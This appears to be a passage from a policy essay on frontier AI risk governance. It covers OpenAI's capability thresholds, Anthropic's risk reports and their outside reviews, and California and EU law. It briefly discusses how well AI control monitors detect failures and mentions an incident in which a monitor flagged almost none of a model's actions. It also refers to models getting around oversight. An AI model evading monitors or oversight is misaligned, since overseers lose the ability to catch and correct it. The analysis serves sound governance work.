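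OpenAI has proposed more definite thresholds, but for capability rather than risk. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For the first level, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures because they come from its internal code.

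The detection rate is still a weak point. In its review of the pilot, METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models with planted flaws or on incidents that people had found. The Mythos Preview update and the August report both include evaluations of the monitors, which is progress. But a monitor's average score on planted flaws may be a poor guide to whether it would catch the next serious failure, since an existing monitor flagged almost none of Mythos 5's actions in Anthropic's own incident.

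The terms of access affect how much a reader can learn from a favourable review. Anthropic could veto or redact any part of the October review of the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. That is reassuring about their review, but readers would never see a review that a company had vetoed. METR had better terms for its November review. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material.

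### Legal requirements

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The act doesn't require an outside review or set a numerical limit on risk.

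The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they would accept, and give regulators a report on each model. In many cases they also need independent evaluators.

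These duties overlap with risk reports but don't replace them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the two sets of rules, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The framework covers OpenAI's released models, and covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

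Most of Anthropic's pathways begin with internal use, so a developer could comply fully at release and still have a weak argument about the months before it. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of this kind of gap, saying that its compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Calvin also objects that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Without that commitment, Anthropic could publish an unfavourable risk report and carry on.
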